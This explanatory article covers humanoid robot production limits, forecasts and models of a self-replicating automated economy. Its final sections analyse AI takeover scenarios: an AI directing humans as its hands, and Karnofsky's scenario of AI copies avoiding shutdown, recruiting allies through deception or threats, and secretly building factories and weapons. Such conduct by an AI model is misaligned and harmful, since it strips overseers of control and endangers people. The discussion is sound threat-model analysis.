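| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 6 times | 20 times |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million | 3 times | 10 times |
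| Torque sensors and precise encoders | 1.25 million | 2.4 times | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 2 times | 6.7 times |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | none | 2.7 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | none | 2.2 times |

Supply is probably larger than these figures suggest, because public data on the parts are scarce. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that robots could use far more of them without causing shortages.

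CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers demand for robot parts nearly impossible to estimate, because there is no standard list of parts for a robot. Humanoids vary a lot, and a small one may need fewer or simpler gearboxes than the design Denain and Rivière chose. Their ceiling could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### The forecast for the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits to forecast production if there is a massive demand shock at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of parts, which leaves about two years of fast growth for humanoids and quadrupeds. Drone production could increase sooner because it doesn't need special factories. The figures below are yearly production rates at the end of 2030.

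| Kind of robot | Achievable | Harder but plausible | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | above 15 million only if things go unusually well |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million (central estimate) | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion looks hard |

The estimates for humanoids are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison, mainly because factories and reducers limit production. Without any shock, humanoid production would reach 3.2 million a year if it doubled every nine months. The "achievable" range is therefore cautious, as long as growth doesn't slow below that rate.

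The middle estimates for humanoids and quadrupeds may not both be achievable. Making 5 to 10 million humanoids takes 30 to 60 million planetary reducers. By Denain and Rivière's figures, each quadruped needs four, so making 8 to 15 million quadrupeds takes another 32 to 60 million. The total is 21 to 40 times current supply, and they consider growth of up to 30 times plausible. Beyond that, makers would have to use other gearboxes in some of the robots or build fewer.

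A high production rate at the end of 2030 also wouldn't mean many robots were already in use. Suppose production stays at 200,000 a year through 2028 and then grows steadily to a rate of 5 to 10 million a year. Factories would have made only about 3 to 5 million humanoids from 2028 through 2030, at most about as many as there are industrial robots today. If each replaced six people, together they would replace less than 1% of the world's labour force.

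### A billion robots from car factories

Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reached a far higher number in January 2025. He argued that if robots could truly replace people in many physical jobs, car factories might switch to making them, as they switched to tanks and planes in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, that is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and half the capacity is lost in the conversion, the same factories could make

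135 billion × 0.5 / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and suggests that it might take less than five years. He presents it as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and adds that it could take much longer and that some part, such as a sensor, might limit production.

The estimate depends heavily on measuring factories by the weight of what they produce, which gives more than nine robots for every car. Measuring by floor space, with Denain and Rivière's densities, gives about one robot for every car, or roughly 80 million a year worldwide if car factories were converted. Weight probably overstates what a factory can do, because a robot has many more precise joints than a car and someone has to assemble and test each one. But floor space may understate it. Tesla's old line in Fremont could make about 100,000 Model S and Model X cars a year, and the company wants to make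 a million robots a year at the same site. That would be about ten robots for every car, close to Todd's ratio. Actual production there will be much better evidence than either calculation.

Todd also assumes that nobody will want the cars. Converting half the factories would still give over 400 million robots a year by his method, so this assumption matters less than the choice of measure.

Parts are a more serious problem. A billion of Denain and Rivière's simple humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current production. At 2 kilowatt-hours each, their batteries would use as much capacity as the world now produces. One reader replied to Todd that the supply of parts usually limits production more than the factory does, because a large car plant depends on a whole region of suppliers and on their suppliers. The reader expected scaling up to take 20 years because workers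 still built such precise machines by hand in laboratories. That looks too pessimistic now that AgiBot has shipped 5,000 humanoids in three months, but the point about suppliers fits Tesla's experience in 2026.

It is also hard to find a historical precedent for growth this fast. To go from 10,000 robots a year, Todd's starting point, to a billion a year in five years, production would have to grow tenfold every year. Starting from about 60,000 in 2026, it would still have to grow sevenfold every year. Synthetic rubber, the fastest case in Denain and Rivière's table, grew 4.65-fold a year. At that rate, robot production would rise from 60,000 to about 130 million a year after five years. Todd calculates that if car factories can't be converted, production that doubled every year would take 17 years to reach a billion.

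Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, pressed Todd to look more closely at how car factories would be converted. Kokotajlo recalled that production of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in a year or two early in the war, then roughly doubled each year. He tentatively concluded that humanoid production could go from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years. Todd replied that tenfold growth for five years sounded like a lot. The aircraft comparison doesn't support Kokotajlo's conclusion, because growing tenfold a year for two years and then doubling for three would raise production from 10,000 to only 8 million a year, which is within Denain and Rivière's plausible range.

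Kokotajlo objected more strongly, because he thought Todd's timeline was too slow for a world in which superintelligent AI managed every stage. In that world, he expected production to reach a billion robots a year within about a year. He also argued that cars and humanoids use much the same components, and that a factory robot could be useful even if it was slow, stayed plugged in and wore out after a year. Such a short life would make mass production easier to start, but it would mean replacing the whole fleet every year.

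A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* gives a much slower estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. The speaker compares this to Waymo, whose cars already drive themselves but will take years to replace most taxis. Denain and Rivière's figures are compatible with the lower end of that range. At 10 million a year, building 100 million robots would take ten years, though continued growth would shorten that.

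### Todd's cost curve

Todd expects demand to be enormous because robots would become very cheap. He uses an experience curve, in which the cost of each unit falls by a fixed share every time cumulative production doubles. The share is 20% for solar panels and ranges from 5% to 40% in other industries, so he chose 20%. If the first *n*₀ robots cost *C*₀ each, the cost after *n* robots is

*C* = *C*₀ × 0.8^log₂(*n* / *n*₀)

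Todd starts from $100,000 per robot. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, and multiplying the cost by 0.8 for each doubling brings it to roughly $10,000. He applies the curve to yearly production instead of the cumulative total, which makes little difference when production is growing fast. Since a humanoid contains only about a tenth of the material in a car, he thinks the cost could eventually fall to about $1,000, or $2,000 if precise parts stay expensive.

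Prices of small humanoids have fallen even faster. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that Unitree cut its price from over $50,000 to $27,300 in 12 to 18 months. It estimates that Unitree still has a gross margin of 67% on the G1, so the robot would cost about $9,000 to make. On Todd's curve, a 45% price cut should take about 2.7 doublings of cumulative production, but Unitree's cumulative production doubled only about twice in 2025. Companies can also cut prices by accepting a lower profit, so Unitree's costs may have fallen less than its prices.

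The G1 is also small, and buyers mostly use it for research and education. Agility's Digit, which works in factories, still costs about $150,000 to build.

The difference affects how much an hour of robot work costs. A $10,000 robot that works day and night for three years costs about $0.40 an hour, and Todd adds about another $0.40 for maintenance and $0.03 for electricity. He estimates that the AI's computing would cost up to $10 an hour at first, but expects this to become negligible within six years. Digit costs about $22 an hour before any human supervision, if it lasts five years, works 40 hours a week and needs $15,000 of maintenance and software a year. Working around the clock would reduce that to about $5. Longer hours, as well as lower prices, could therefore make robots cheap enough for a demand shock, but only if the robots could do the work.

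### Forecasts from banks and makers

Banks have published many forecasts for humanoid robots, but they have an interest in optimistic ones because they earn money when shares in the robot companies are sold or traded. The robot makers share that interest because they need investors and customers. So do research firms, though less strongly, because they sell more reports when a market is growing.

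Goldman Sachs expects 1.4 million humanoids a year by 2035, four times its earlier forecast, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). The bank raised its forecast in January 2024 because AI models for robots had improved faster than expected and the cost of materials had fallen by about 40%. It had expected costs to fall by only 15% to 20% a year, Forethought notes.

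In June 2026 Morgan Stanley forecast sales of 446,000 humanoids a year in China by 2030, according to an article from the Shanghai Stock Exchange. A researcher quoted in the article says the bank has repeatedly raised its forecasts. Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000 worldwide in 2030, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). IDC's September forecast was more than 750,000.

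These forecasts are lower than Denain and Rivière's because they don't assume a sudden leap in what robots can do. Growing from 59,000 robots in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030 would mean doubling every 16 months or slightly less, and even Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million would mean doubling every 11 months. Both would be much slower than the recent pace.

Few forecasts are old enough to check, and 2026 isn't quite over. The table compares some of them with what has happened so far.

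| Forecaster | Forecast for 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley (bank) | about 28,000 sales in China | about 30,000 shipments by September |
| Bank of America (bank) | 90,000 shipments worldwide | probably 54,000 to 59,000 |
| AgiBot (maker) | more than 10,000 | about 14,300 by September |
| Tesla (maker) | 100,000 Optimus robots | roughly 11,000, at 500 a week from August |

Fortune reported Morgan Stanley's forecast in June. The result beside it assumes that China received 78% of the shipments Counterpoint counted, which is the share IDC found for the first half of the year. Morgan Stanley also excludes robots used in trials or internally, so its forecast may have been more accurate than it looks.

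Banks' forecasts have been both too high and too low, and the makers' targets have depended mostly on what they were trying to build. AgiBot sells many half-size robots for shows and research, while Tesla is still trying to make a hand that can survive factory work. Musk now expects to deliver the first Optimus robots to other companies around the end of 2027, and he hopes that by then they will no longer wear out after a month of use.

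Counterpoint Research predicted humanoid robot sales more accurately than it predicted how buyers would use the robots. It forecast more than 100,000 humanoids installed in total by 2027, and installations should pass that number in the first half of that year. It also forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would take 72% of new installations in 2027, but in the first half of 2026, factories and warehouses took 18%.

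## How fast could robots multiply once they build one another?

The forecasts in the previous section assume that people run the factories. If machines could do that work, each new batch of robots could build and staff more factories, mines and power stations, which would help produce still more robots. This feedback loop would drive the industrial explosion mentioned in the first section. In a May 2025 research note on the explosion for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect a whole network of factories to copy itself, rather than any single robot. Machines in the network would make parts for other machines, and many of them would look nothing like a person.

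### Why machines must do nearly all the work

A robot factory without workers still depends on people if human miners, drivers and chip technicians supply it. Suppose people must do a share *h* of the work behind each unit of output. Once machines do the rest, all workers can move to the remaining tasks, and production can grow to at most 1/*h* times its old level before workers run short.

| Share of work that needs people | Limit on production | Doublings before the limit |
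|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times today's | 1 |
| 20% | 5 times | 2.3 |
| 5% | 20 times | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100 times | 6.6 |

Binder uses the 5% case to argue that a few hard-to-automate tasks wouldn't matter much, because somebody would probably have automated them by the time production had grown 20-fold. That may be right, but the calculation assumes that anyone can do the remaining jobs. If they take years to learn, production will reach its limit sooner. The share of work that still needs people is also far above 5% today. In the earlier example, a million humanoids in well-chosen jobs did the work of 450,000 people but needed 200,000 staff, a share of 44%. At that share, production could only slightly more than double.

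The economists Jones and Tonetti build the same limit into a model of automation. Every task in the model is essential, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite. One reader of Forethought's note complained that it ignored Amdahl's law, a similar rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job can't cut the total time below what the other parts take. Neither point rules out an industrial explosion, since a finite limit could still be 100 times today's output. But a loop that is only 80% automated would stall after about two doublings.

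### Forethought's two estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways, assuming today's machinery and plenty of AI to control it. The first asks how long factories would take to produce their own value in new equipment:

doubling time ≈ value of physical capital / value added per year

Value added is what a factory's output is worth, minus the materials and services it bought. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives 2.1 years. (The note prints the fraction upside down and gives both amounts in billions. They must be trillions, because Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion.)

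Strictly speaking, 2.1 years is a payback time. If new equipment starts work at once, growth compounds, and the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) times as long, or about 17 months. Wear and tear lengthens this, because some of the output has to replace old machines.

Davidson and Hadshar also adjust the 2.1-year estimate for other factors. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour, both of which would lengthen the estimate. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on a doubling time of about a year or less.

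Their second method divides the cost of a humanoid by what it could earn:

$100,000 / $240,000 per year ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

The note also prints this ratio upside down. The $240,000 is the yearly output of the ideal robot described earlier, which replaces six workers. Binder's $30,000 robot, which pays for itself in six weeks, would earn about $263,000 a year. Nearly all of the gap between six weeks and five months therefore comes from the different prices assumed for the robot.

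Both payback times are too short to be realistic doubling times, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A company might spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production. If the number of factories has to double every year, that part of a robot's cost becomes about ten times higher. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks. With these corrections, Davidson and Hadshar's estimate rises to one or two years. They then assume that half the cost of a robot pays for human thinking, which AI would provide almost for free, and this lowers their estimate to about a year.

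The two methods agree on a year, but this is weak evidence because both rely on rough adjustments of a factor of two or more. Davidson also conceded, in reply to a reader, that the calculations assume the economy reinvests everything it makes. Today it reinvests about 20%, and at that rate doublings would take five times as long. The note also gives differing estimates of the first doubling time, around a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

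### Binder's calculation for the whole economy

The number of factories can't keep doubling for long unless supplies of steel, electricity and transport double too. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, accounts for this with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The row for electricity, for example, shows how much aluminium smelters and bakeries each buy. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to forecast American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

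The mathematics comes from John von Neumann, who published a simple linear model of optimal growth in the late 1930s, according to *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012). The model gives the highest constant rate at which all industries can grow together if all output goes back into production.

Suppose an economy makes only machines and electricity. Making $1 of machines a year takes $1 of factory equipment and $0.25 of electricity, and making $1 of electricity a year takes $4 of power-station equipment. Making $1 of machines a year therefore requires $1 of equipment in the factory and 0.25 × $4 = $1 in the power station. Since $2 of equipment produces $1 of new equipment a year, the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 per year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.5, or 1.4 years. If power stations needed half as much equipment, it would double in just over one year, with no change to the factories.

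With hundreds of industries, the condition is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry. *A* gives the materials each industry uses up, *D* gives the equipment it must replace, and *B* gives the equipment it needs to own. The fastest possible growth rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation.

Binder's August 2026 article uses the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and finds that a fully automated economy could double about every year. The technical series uses 398 of those industries and adds two, one that makes robots and one that supplies computing. The table below converts its growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

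| Assumption | Today's working hours | Plants run as in a wartime emergency | Every hour of the week, no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing cost nothing | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots cost $30,000, and computing has a price | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| New equipment and buildings take time to enter use | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
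| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. His article also gives a doubling time of 20 months if the economy reinvests only half its output. That figure seems to leave out construction delays, since the table gives a little over two years when it includes both the delays and the lower reinvestment.

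The robots themselves have little effect on the doubling time. Making them takes 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, and data centres take another 0.5%. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the emergency case rises from 11 to 18 months. Most of what has to multiply is buildings, machine tools, furnaces and power stations, which is why a robot could pay for itself in six weeks while the economy took a year to double.

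Growth is much slower today because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

Binder also ran a coarser version of the model for 18 rich countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data looked faulty, the average doubling time was 1.3 years, and Germany's was the longest at 1.8 years. The result therefore doesn't depend on something peculiar to American industry. China would be the more interesting case, but Binder couldn't find reliable data for it.

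### The first doubling takes longer

A yearly doubling applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries, and no economy has it now. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output but 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would have to rise from 5% to 20%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly the United States could reach that mix without reducing what people consume today. He uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as a rough measure of the size of the economy.

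| Output of utilities | Today's working hours | Emergency working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

In the emergency case, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. With a half-year construction delay and people consuming half of the output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years instead of 2.4, and the second takes 2.3 years instead of 1.4.

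These years count from when machines can replace all human workers. Until then, the limits on factories run by people still apply, though AI might also raise output by directing human workers better.

In a simpler model from the same paper, total output doubles in about five years if investors initially put 13% of national income into a self-reproducing robot sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. Because growth is exponential, weak early investment would delay an industrial explosion by years rather than prevent it.

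### Could doublings shrink to days?

Binder's main estimate assumes no new technology. Davidson and Hadshar expect the loop of robots building robots to speed up because manufacturers learn as they produce more. If robots and the factories that make them become twice as easy to build, the same resources can produce twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

How soon that would happen depends on the experience curve, which is how fast costs fall as production grows. Costs have halved after about three doublings of production in the economy as a whole, 1 to 2.5 in hardware industries, and as many as ten for some chemicals. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar use a range of one to five doublings.

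Suppose that the first doublings take a year each and that the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three take three years, the next three take 1.5 years, and the next three take nine months. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6

Taken literally, the world would have infinitely many robots after six years, so the curve has to fail at some point.

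Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate the growth in robot numbers until the robots run out of energy. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each, a billion times as many as anyone had built. By then, their curves give a doubling time of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case, and less than a second in the aggressive case. The last result is absurd, which is a good reason to distrust this method for such large increases.

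Comparisons with living things are a little better. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours. Forethought's note concludes that robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks, and calls this an upper bound. After a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Engineers might do better than evolution, but rebuilding an economy may require a range of work that fruit flies can't do.

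Another reader pointed out that most animals grow by eating compounds that other organisms have already made. He estimated that this growth takes about 1 megajoule of energy per kilogram, whereas industry uses around 100 to turn rock into finished machines. Davidson replied that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight. But duckweed gets its raw materials from air and water without smelting anything, so it is still an imperfect model for a robot factory.

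Experience curves can also flatten. *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (Vinding, 2021) argues that innovation is slowing and that many technologies are already close to their physical limits. Davidson accepts that curves probably level off near the limits of a given technology, until research opens up a new approach. This is a serious problem for doubling times of days, but less so for Binder's yearly doubling, which needs no innovation beyond the automation itself.

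Construction time is a more direct limit. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a simple model in which capital produces *k* times its own value each year, and new capital starts work only after a delay of *τ* years. The growth rate is then the solution of

*g* = *k* e^(−*gτ*)

The table shows what happens with a delay of six months.

| Yearly output per unit of capital (*k*) | Doubling time without a delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
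|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 6 weeks |

Making everything 100 times cheaper would not cut the doubling time to days unless building times also shrank. Costs and building times might fall together, since smaller and simpler machines are quicker to make, but an experience curve for cost can't be used to predict the time taken by steps such as the setting of concrete.

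Binder's own estimate for faster growth is more modest, with a doubling time of four to eight months. It assumes changes that would be possible in an economy without human workers, which wouldn't need offices or driver's cabs and could use cheap machines that wear out quickly. Such an economy could also bring back some production methods from as early as 1947, which used more labour and less equipment.

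### Construction, energy and minerals

Some economists object to the type of model behind these forecasts. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, criticises forecasters, including Davidson, for relying on the AK model. This model takes a standard formula for output, *Y* = *A* *K*^α *L*^(1−α), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is technology, and sets α to 1. Output then grows in proportion to capital, with no diminishing returns.

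Binder's model has the same property. It would describe today's economy poorly, because a second excavator is of little use without a second driver. The assumption becomes much more reasonable if the economy can also manufacture robot drivers. But ore, land and sunlight don't multiply, and some things take time to build however many robots are available.

A new mine, for example, normally takes over a decade of exploration and study, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction, according to one reader of Forethought's note. Davidson replied that even with a three-year building time, robots could double every year if each three-year cycle produced eight times as many mines as the last. This would work only if somebody started the mines years before the demand arrived, on deposits that geologists had already explored. Binder finds that even if every building took two years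 to enter use, the doubling time in the emergency case would rise only from 11 to about 17 months.

Energy is a tighter limit. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy that went into building it. The growth rate of an economy that runs on that source can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time. A reader of Forethought's note cited payback times of one to four years for solar panels, which means the minimum doubling time is between 8 months and 2.8 years.

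Binder gets similar results. In the emergency case, without construction delays, an economy powered by solar panels and batteries would double in about 18 months and a nuclear-powered one in about 17. The solar figure is probably too low because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees isn't enough. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth, but cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown about fourfold, and burning coal on that scale would severely damage the climate.

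Future solar panels could take much less time to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Binder has outlined a thin plastic solar sheet designed to last only a year, which might allow energy production to double within weeks. It relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, so we can infer little from it about the first few doublings.

Metals seem less of a problem. Binder estimates that if the economy grew tenfold, copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne, because the remaining ore would be poorer. But mining is only about 1% of output, and costlier metals would lengthen the doubling time by less than a month. Rare metals are harder to judge. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another posting of the first part of the series, calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole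 economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of both as prices rose, but electronics depend on gold to some extent.

### Chips

Several people expect advanced chips to limit growth more than metals or energy would. One reader of the same posting argued that chip-making is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to deliver, that even huge spending might not double production every year.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the capital that an automated economy needs, so the economy could offset long lead times by expanding chip production earlier. He added that he hadn't investigated chips in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables.

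This is one of the weaker points in the calculation. An input-output table measures an industry's output in money, so a shortage of one irreplaceable machine looks the same as a general need for more investment. It is also very uncertain how much computing is required. Binder assumes that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match a human brain, which would let a single server replace over a hundred workers, but the estimate he relies on has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. He accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth substantially, though he expects those costs to fall quickly.

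### Would anyone want it, and could governments stop it?

Another reader asked who would buy the output of an economy that doubled so fast, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings, so ordinary demand could support growth at first. After that, growth would depend on less ordinary demand. Other readers suggested arms races, vast ideological projects, or AI systems that expand for their own purposes.

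Governments could also ban this kind of growth. Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and a country that banned it would fall behind any that allowed it. If production doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that a country that waived building permits could soon have most of the world's industry.

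The argument is strongest against a ban in a single country. It is weaker if a few governments control the supply of advanced chips, because a country that wanted an automated economy might then be unable to obtain the AI needed to run it. Binder's growth rates can't show whether a ban would hold, because they describe what machines could do if people let them.

### Could the AI run the robots?

Everything above depends on machines being able to replace human workers. Binder expects that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, because some remote work, such as animation and mechanical engineering, requires spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He doesn't consider hardware the main obstacle.

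The robot tests described earlier support Binder's view of the hardware, since people steering robots with simple grippers completed every physical task. But GPT-6 Astra was far too slow for most real work and mostly failed with many-jointed hands. An AI could be very good at mathematics and programming, and do most office work, without the fast control that Binder's premise includes. He wrote in August 2026 that current systems weren't close to meeting that premise.

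For this reason, the calculation can't show whether or when an industrial explosion will begin. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post about an interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) writes that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

Robots must also last long enough to pay for their own replacements, which better AI alone wouldn't ensure. Binder's $30,000 robot needs six weeks of continuous work to earn back its cost. Musk still hopes to stop Optimus from wearing out after a month. At that lifespan, even a perfectly controlled robot would break down before the six weeks were up.

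## Does a shortage of capable robots protect humans from AI?

People have to repair robots that wear out within a month, along with nearly everything else that keeps AI running. Some writers conclude that an AI couldn't turn against people without destroying itself. Their critics reply that an AI could get people to work for it, that violence takes less skill than repair work, and that an AI could wait until people had built enough robots.

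### What AI still needs from people

The research group AI Impacts argues that "murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI), because AI depends on people for electricity and chips. People run the power stations, and the grid contains many parts that break and need replacing. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, so if chips of all ages were equally common, between 14% and 20% would fail each year. Each step in making new ones depends on a few companies, and much of the knowledge is held only by engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship.

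An AI might work out for itself how to make chips and run its own power grid, but it couldn't be sure of succeeding without practice. People would notice this practice much more easily than they would notice the AI lying about its goals. This is a good argument as long as the AI has to practice in secret, but it fails if chip companies train AI to do the work because doing so is profitable.

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, defended a similar view in a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, published by Asterisk. He pointed to jobs such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and pulling cables through crawl spaces, which are spread around the world. Even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there to do the rest. Lee also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart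 the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on the industry's unwritten knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Nobody has done a proper count, but the guess seems reasonable. The American energy sector alone employed about 8.5 million people in 2024 (Fortune, *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI*, 2026), although most of them serve customers other than data centres.

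If 10 million of these people do physical work, replacing them would take 40 million humanoids, using the earlier estimate that each humanoid replaces a quarter of a worker in a well-chosen job. Today's robots also can't do most of these jobs. If each robot replaced six workers, like Forethought's ideal robot, about 1.7 million would be enough. The world has fewer than 60,000 humanoids, so an AI that lost all human help today would have far too few on either assumption.

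The dependence argument is therefore strong against one danger, an AI that suddenly kills everyone and carries on alone. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and understands what it needs to survive. AI Impacts accepts that it doesn't apply to an AI without such goals, but notes that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power. The argument is much weaker against an AI that wants people alive and working.

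### People as hands for an AI

An AI that can't repair a power line might still be able to tell a person how to do it. Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, described this on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Billions of smartphones have a camera, a microphone and a speaker. With a phone and a headset, an untrained worker could follow an AI's instructions and become productive by "just being the hands for an AI".

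Forethought treats AI-directed human labour as the first stage of an industrial explosion, before robots take over. AI would coach individual workers, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the resulting increase in physical output by multiplying three gains:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

They round this down to about 10 and stress that they are uncertain about each number.

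The factor of 2 for better workers comes from studies within firms, in which the best workers produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Reaching 2 would require nearly everyone to match the best, or some people to exceed them. An AI can tell someone through an earpiece which valve to close, but it can't provide strength or years of practice with a welding torch.

The factor of 3 is the gap between top firms and the average firm. Some of this gap is probably due to top firms' better machines, which advice alone wouldn't provide. Top firms may also employ better workers, in which case the calculation counts part of the gain twice.

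The last factor assumes that office workers take up manual work after AI replaces them. For the manual workforce to double, the number of people switching would have to match the number already doing manual work. The new workers would also need tools. In the standard output formula from the previous section, with capital's share α set at one third, doubling the number of workers without adding equipment multiplies output by only 2^(2/3), or about 1.6.

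The table compares Forethought's figures with a more cautious set.

| Source of the gain | Forethought | More cautious | Assumption behind the cautious figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 | 1.5 | low end of the studies |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 2 | firms get halfway to the level of the best |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.3 | 50% more workers, no new equipment |
| Total | 12, rounded to 10 | about 4 | |

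Even a fourfold increase may be too high an estimate for industries that rely on expensive equipment. Giving a steel furnace's operators better advice can't make it produce four times as much. In Binder's calculations, running all plants around the clock cuts the economy's doubling time from 14 months to 6, which implies that the same equipment could produce a little over twice as much. Construction might gain more, since it depends more on labour and planning.

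Shulman suggests a gain of 5 to 10 times, partly because skilled workers in rich countries earn more than ten times the world's average income. He acknowledges that his estimate leaves out the time needed to build new tools. The income gap also reflects better machines, roads and institutions, so coaching could close only part of it. Binder estimates that the first doubling would take several years, which also makes a quick tenfold increase look unlikely, although his model may omit some of the gains from better management.

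Whether a robot shortage protects humans depends more on who could refuse to work. A few thousand chip engineers could stop production today because nobody else knows how to run their machines. If an AI could coach almost anyone through the job, it could replace the engineers with any willing people nearby, though it would still need a very large number of them in the right places. Lee told Asterisk that a society where an AI directs people through earpieces might be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

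However, people might work for a hostile AI without realising it. One reader of Understanding AI pointed out that workers in an Amazon warehouse already follow a computer system's instructions about what to pack. Another noted that anyone who earns money from remote work can hire people in cities they will never visit, and an AI could do the same.

### Could an AI hire a secret army?

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could overpower humanity without being much cleverer than people. His argument relies on numbers. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 per second. The computers used for training could then run

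10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years

That would be enough for about 300 million copies working for a year. With Binder's figure of 10^15 operations per second, the number would be about 30 million.

These copies would have no bodies, and people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks they would first need property where they were safe from shutdown. They could recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises of good treatment later, and the allies could rent land and servers in their own names. The copies could then earn money, do weapons research and eventually build factories there.

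In a reply in the comments at Understanding AI, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers trying to build killer robots. He argued that a large factory would need a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory workers would probably realise what they were building, and some would tell the government. A factory on a remote island would first need a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Lee accepts that small secret workshops could accumulate many small arms, but he thinks a global war would also require large equipment.

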